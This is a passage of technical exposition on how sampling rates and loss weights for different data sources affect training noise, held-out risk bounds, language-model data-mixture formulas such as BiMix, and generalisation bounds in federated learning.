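In training with random batches, drawing a source's examples twice as often doubles its weight, and so does doubling their losses. If source i supplies a share q_i of each batch and its losses are multiplied by s_i, its weight in the objective is proportional to q_i s_i. Combinations of q_i and s_i with the same product give the same objective but different amounts of noise in the gradient.

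*Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two choices separately. For the loss weights, it uses linear regression in which all sources share the same true parameters but source i's labels have noise variance σ_i². Aitken's 1935 theorem implies that each example should be weighted in proportion to 1/σ_i². The weight of a whole source is then proportional to m_i/σ_i², the same form as the variance-minimising weights derived earlier for a fixed model.

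If two sources have n examples each, similar inputs, and noise variances of 1 and 20, the variance of the estimated parameters is, up to a common factor, 5.25/n with pooled weights, 1/n with the cleaner source alone and 0.95/n with the best weights. Pooling is much worse than discarding the noisy source, and the best weights are only slightly better than discarding it. This comparison assumes that both sources have the same true parameters. If they differ, the cleaner source may also be the less relevant one, and noise variances do not measure that mismatch.

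For the sampling weights, let b_i be the number of examples from source i in a batch, and let g_i² be the variance of a single example's gradient within that source. If the losses are rescaled so that the objective stays the same, the variance of the batch gradient is

Σ_i α_i² g_i²/b_i.

This has the same form as the variance of the weighted empirical risk, with the batch counts b_i in place of the sample counts m_i. For a fixed batch size, it is smallest when b_i is proportional to α_i g_i. Suppose clients A and C have equal weights, their gradients have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a batch holds 40 examples.

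| Examples from A and C in each batch | Gradient variance |
|---|---|
| 36 and 4, roughly in proportion to their data | 0.57 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.125 |
| 10 and 30 | 0.10 |

In Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao's experiments, sampling high-weight groups more often usually worked better with standard settings than multiplying their losses. This may be partly because scaling up the losses of a rarely sampled client is the noisiest option.

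Sampling rates and loss weights can favour different sources, so a single number per source cannot set both. In one of Salmani and colleagues' simulations, the source with noisier labels also had much larger inputs, and so more variable gradients. The sampling rule drew more examples from this source, while the loss weight was higher for the cleaner source.

Because a flexible model's training errors can hide the noise, Salmani and colleagues estimate it from examples the model has not yet trained on. For losses other than squared error, they choose the weights by minimising a bound. Let π_i be source i's weight in the target and π_i w_i its weight in training. With k_i held-out examples from source i, the squared difference between the target risk and the weighted held-out loss is at most

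2(Σ_i π_i(1 − w_i)L_i)² + C Σ_i π_i² w_i² Var_i/k_i,

where L_i and Var_i are the mean and variance of the loss on source i, and C is a constant. The two terms again represent mismatch and sampling error, but the mismatch is for the current model instead of the worst model in the class. The resulting rule raises the weights of high-loss sources when the training objective understates the target loss and lowers them when it overstates it. It also lowers a source's weight if its losses vary widely.

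The only test on a neural network is small. Salmani and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two random groups, flipped each label in one group with probability 0.2, and trained a network with 100 hidden units, using each image at most once. The loss weights improved on uniform weights. The sampling rule did not help, probably because the two groups had similar images and therefore similar gradient variances.

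### What language-model training adds

Language models usually train on each text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to fit every example, which would make the weights irrelevant. Developers can also measure the loss on new text before training on it, which avoids the bias of training losses. Salmani and colleagues note that developers commonly assign one weight to each domain, such as Wikipedia or computer code. Their analysis suggests using separate weights for how often a domain appears and how much its losses count. They leave tests on language models to future work, in part because successive words in a text are not independent examples.

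Research on data mixtures supports one feature of the bounds. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, survey formulas that predict a language model's loss from the proportions of its training data. One of them, BiMix, predicts the loss on domain i after s training steps as

(A_i/r_i^a)(B_i/s^b + C_i),

where r_i is the domain's share of the data and the other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. As s grows, the loss approaches A_i C_i/r_i^a, which still depends on the share. In the bounds, too, more data reduces the sampling error but not the mismatch. If a were 0.1, for example, doubling a domain's share would lower its loss by about 7% at any stage of training.

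BiMix has no term for the number of distinct texts, so it does not test how the bounds depend on effective sample size. Sampling a small domain more often eventually repeats texts, and repeated texts provide less information than new ones. UtiliMax, another method in the survey, explicitly limits such oversampling.

RegMix, a method from research on data mixtures, compares mixtures on small models and assumes that their ranking stays the same for larger ones. If it does, candidate weights can also be tested on target data using small models, so the many training runs in a grid search take much less compute. The assumption is riskier if the large model can fit all its data and the small one cannot, because the weights may then affect only the small model.

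### Bounds below 1 for trained federated networks

The classical bounds guarantee nothing for large networks, but the information-theoretic bounds in *Generalization in Federated Learning* stayed below 1 and close to the measured generalisation gap. The paper's experiments used FedAvg with five local passes per round for 300 rounds. The network for handwritten digits had about 170,000 parameters and the one for CIFAR-10 about a million. One set of experiments used 50 clients with 10, 50, 100 or 250 examples each. Another used 10 to 50 clients with 100 examples each for the digits or 50 each for CIFAR-10.

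The coin tosses behind these bounds also decide which example of each pair the network trains on, and the researchers estimate how much the network's losses reveal about each toss. Suppose a network makes no errors on its training examples and errs on 20% of fresh ones. Comparing the two losses reveals the coin toss in 20% of pairs, so the information is 0.2 ln 2, or 0.139. The first type of bound limits the gap between training and fresh error to √(2 × 0.139) = 0.53. A second type, designed for low training error, gives 0.22, close to the true gap of 0.20. In the experiments, the second type was tighter on the digits, while the first was usually tighter on CIFAR-10, where the training error was still substantial after 300 rounds.

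These results do not show whether the bounds can rank client weights, because every client had the same number of examples and the same weight. For weights fixed in advance, the argument for the first type of bound extends to

Σ_i (α_i/m_i) Σ_j √(2I_ij),

where I_ij is the information that the losses reveal about example j of client i. If I_ij were proportional to the square of the example's weight, α_i/m_i, this sum would be proportional to V, and the bound would rank weights by effective sample size. If the network fits every example and ends at the same model for all positive weights, I_ij would not depend on the weights at all. Experiments with unequal weights could show which case is closer to practice.

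Even then, the bounds would be an inefficient way to choose weights. Estimating them takes many training runs for each choice of weights, and the network's losses on held-out examples. Anyone with those losses can estimate the gap between training loss and risk directly. The bounds also use the same client weights for training loss and risk, so they do not measure the mismatch with a different target.

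Differential privacy gives a bound without repeated training. It adds noise to limit how much the trained model can reveal about any one example or client, and a parameter ε sets that limit. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and ε = 1 for both examples and whole clients, the bound in *Generalization in Federated Learning* limits the expected gap to 0.28 for a network of any size. However, the noise may raise the training loss, and the bound again assumes equal weights.
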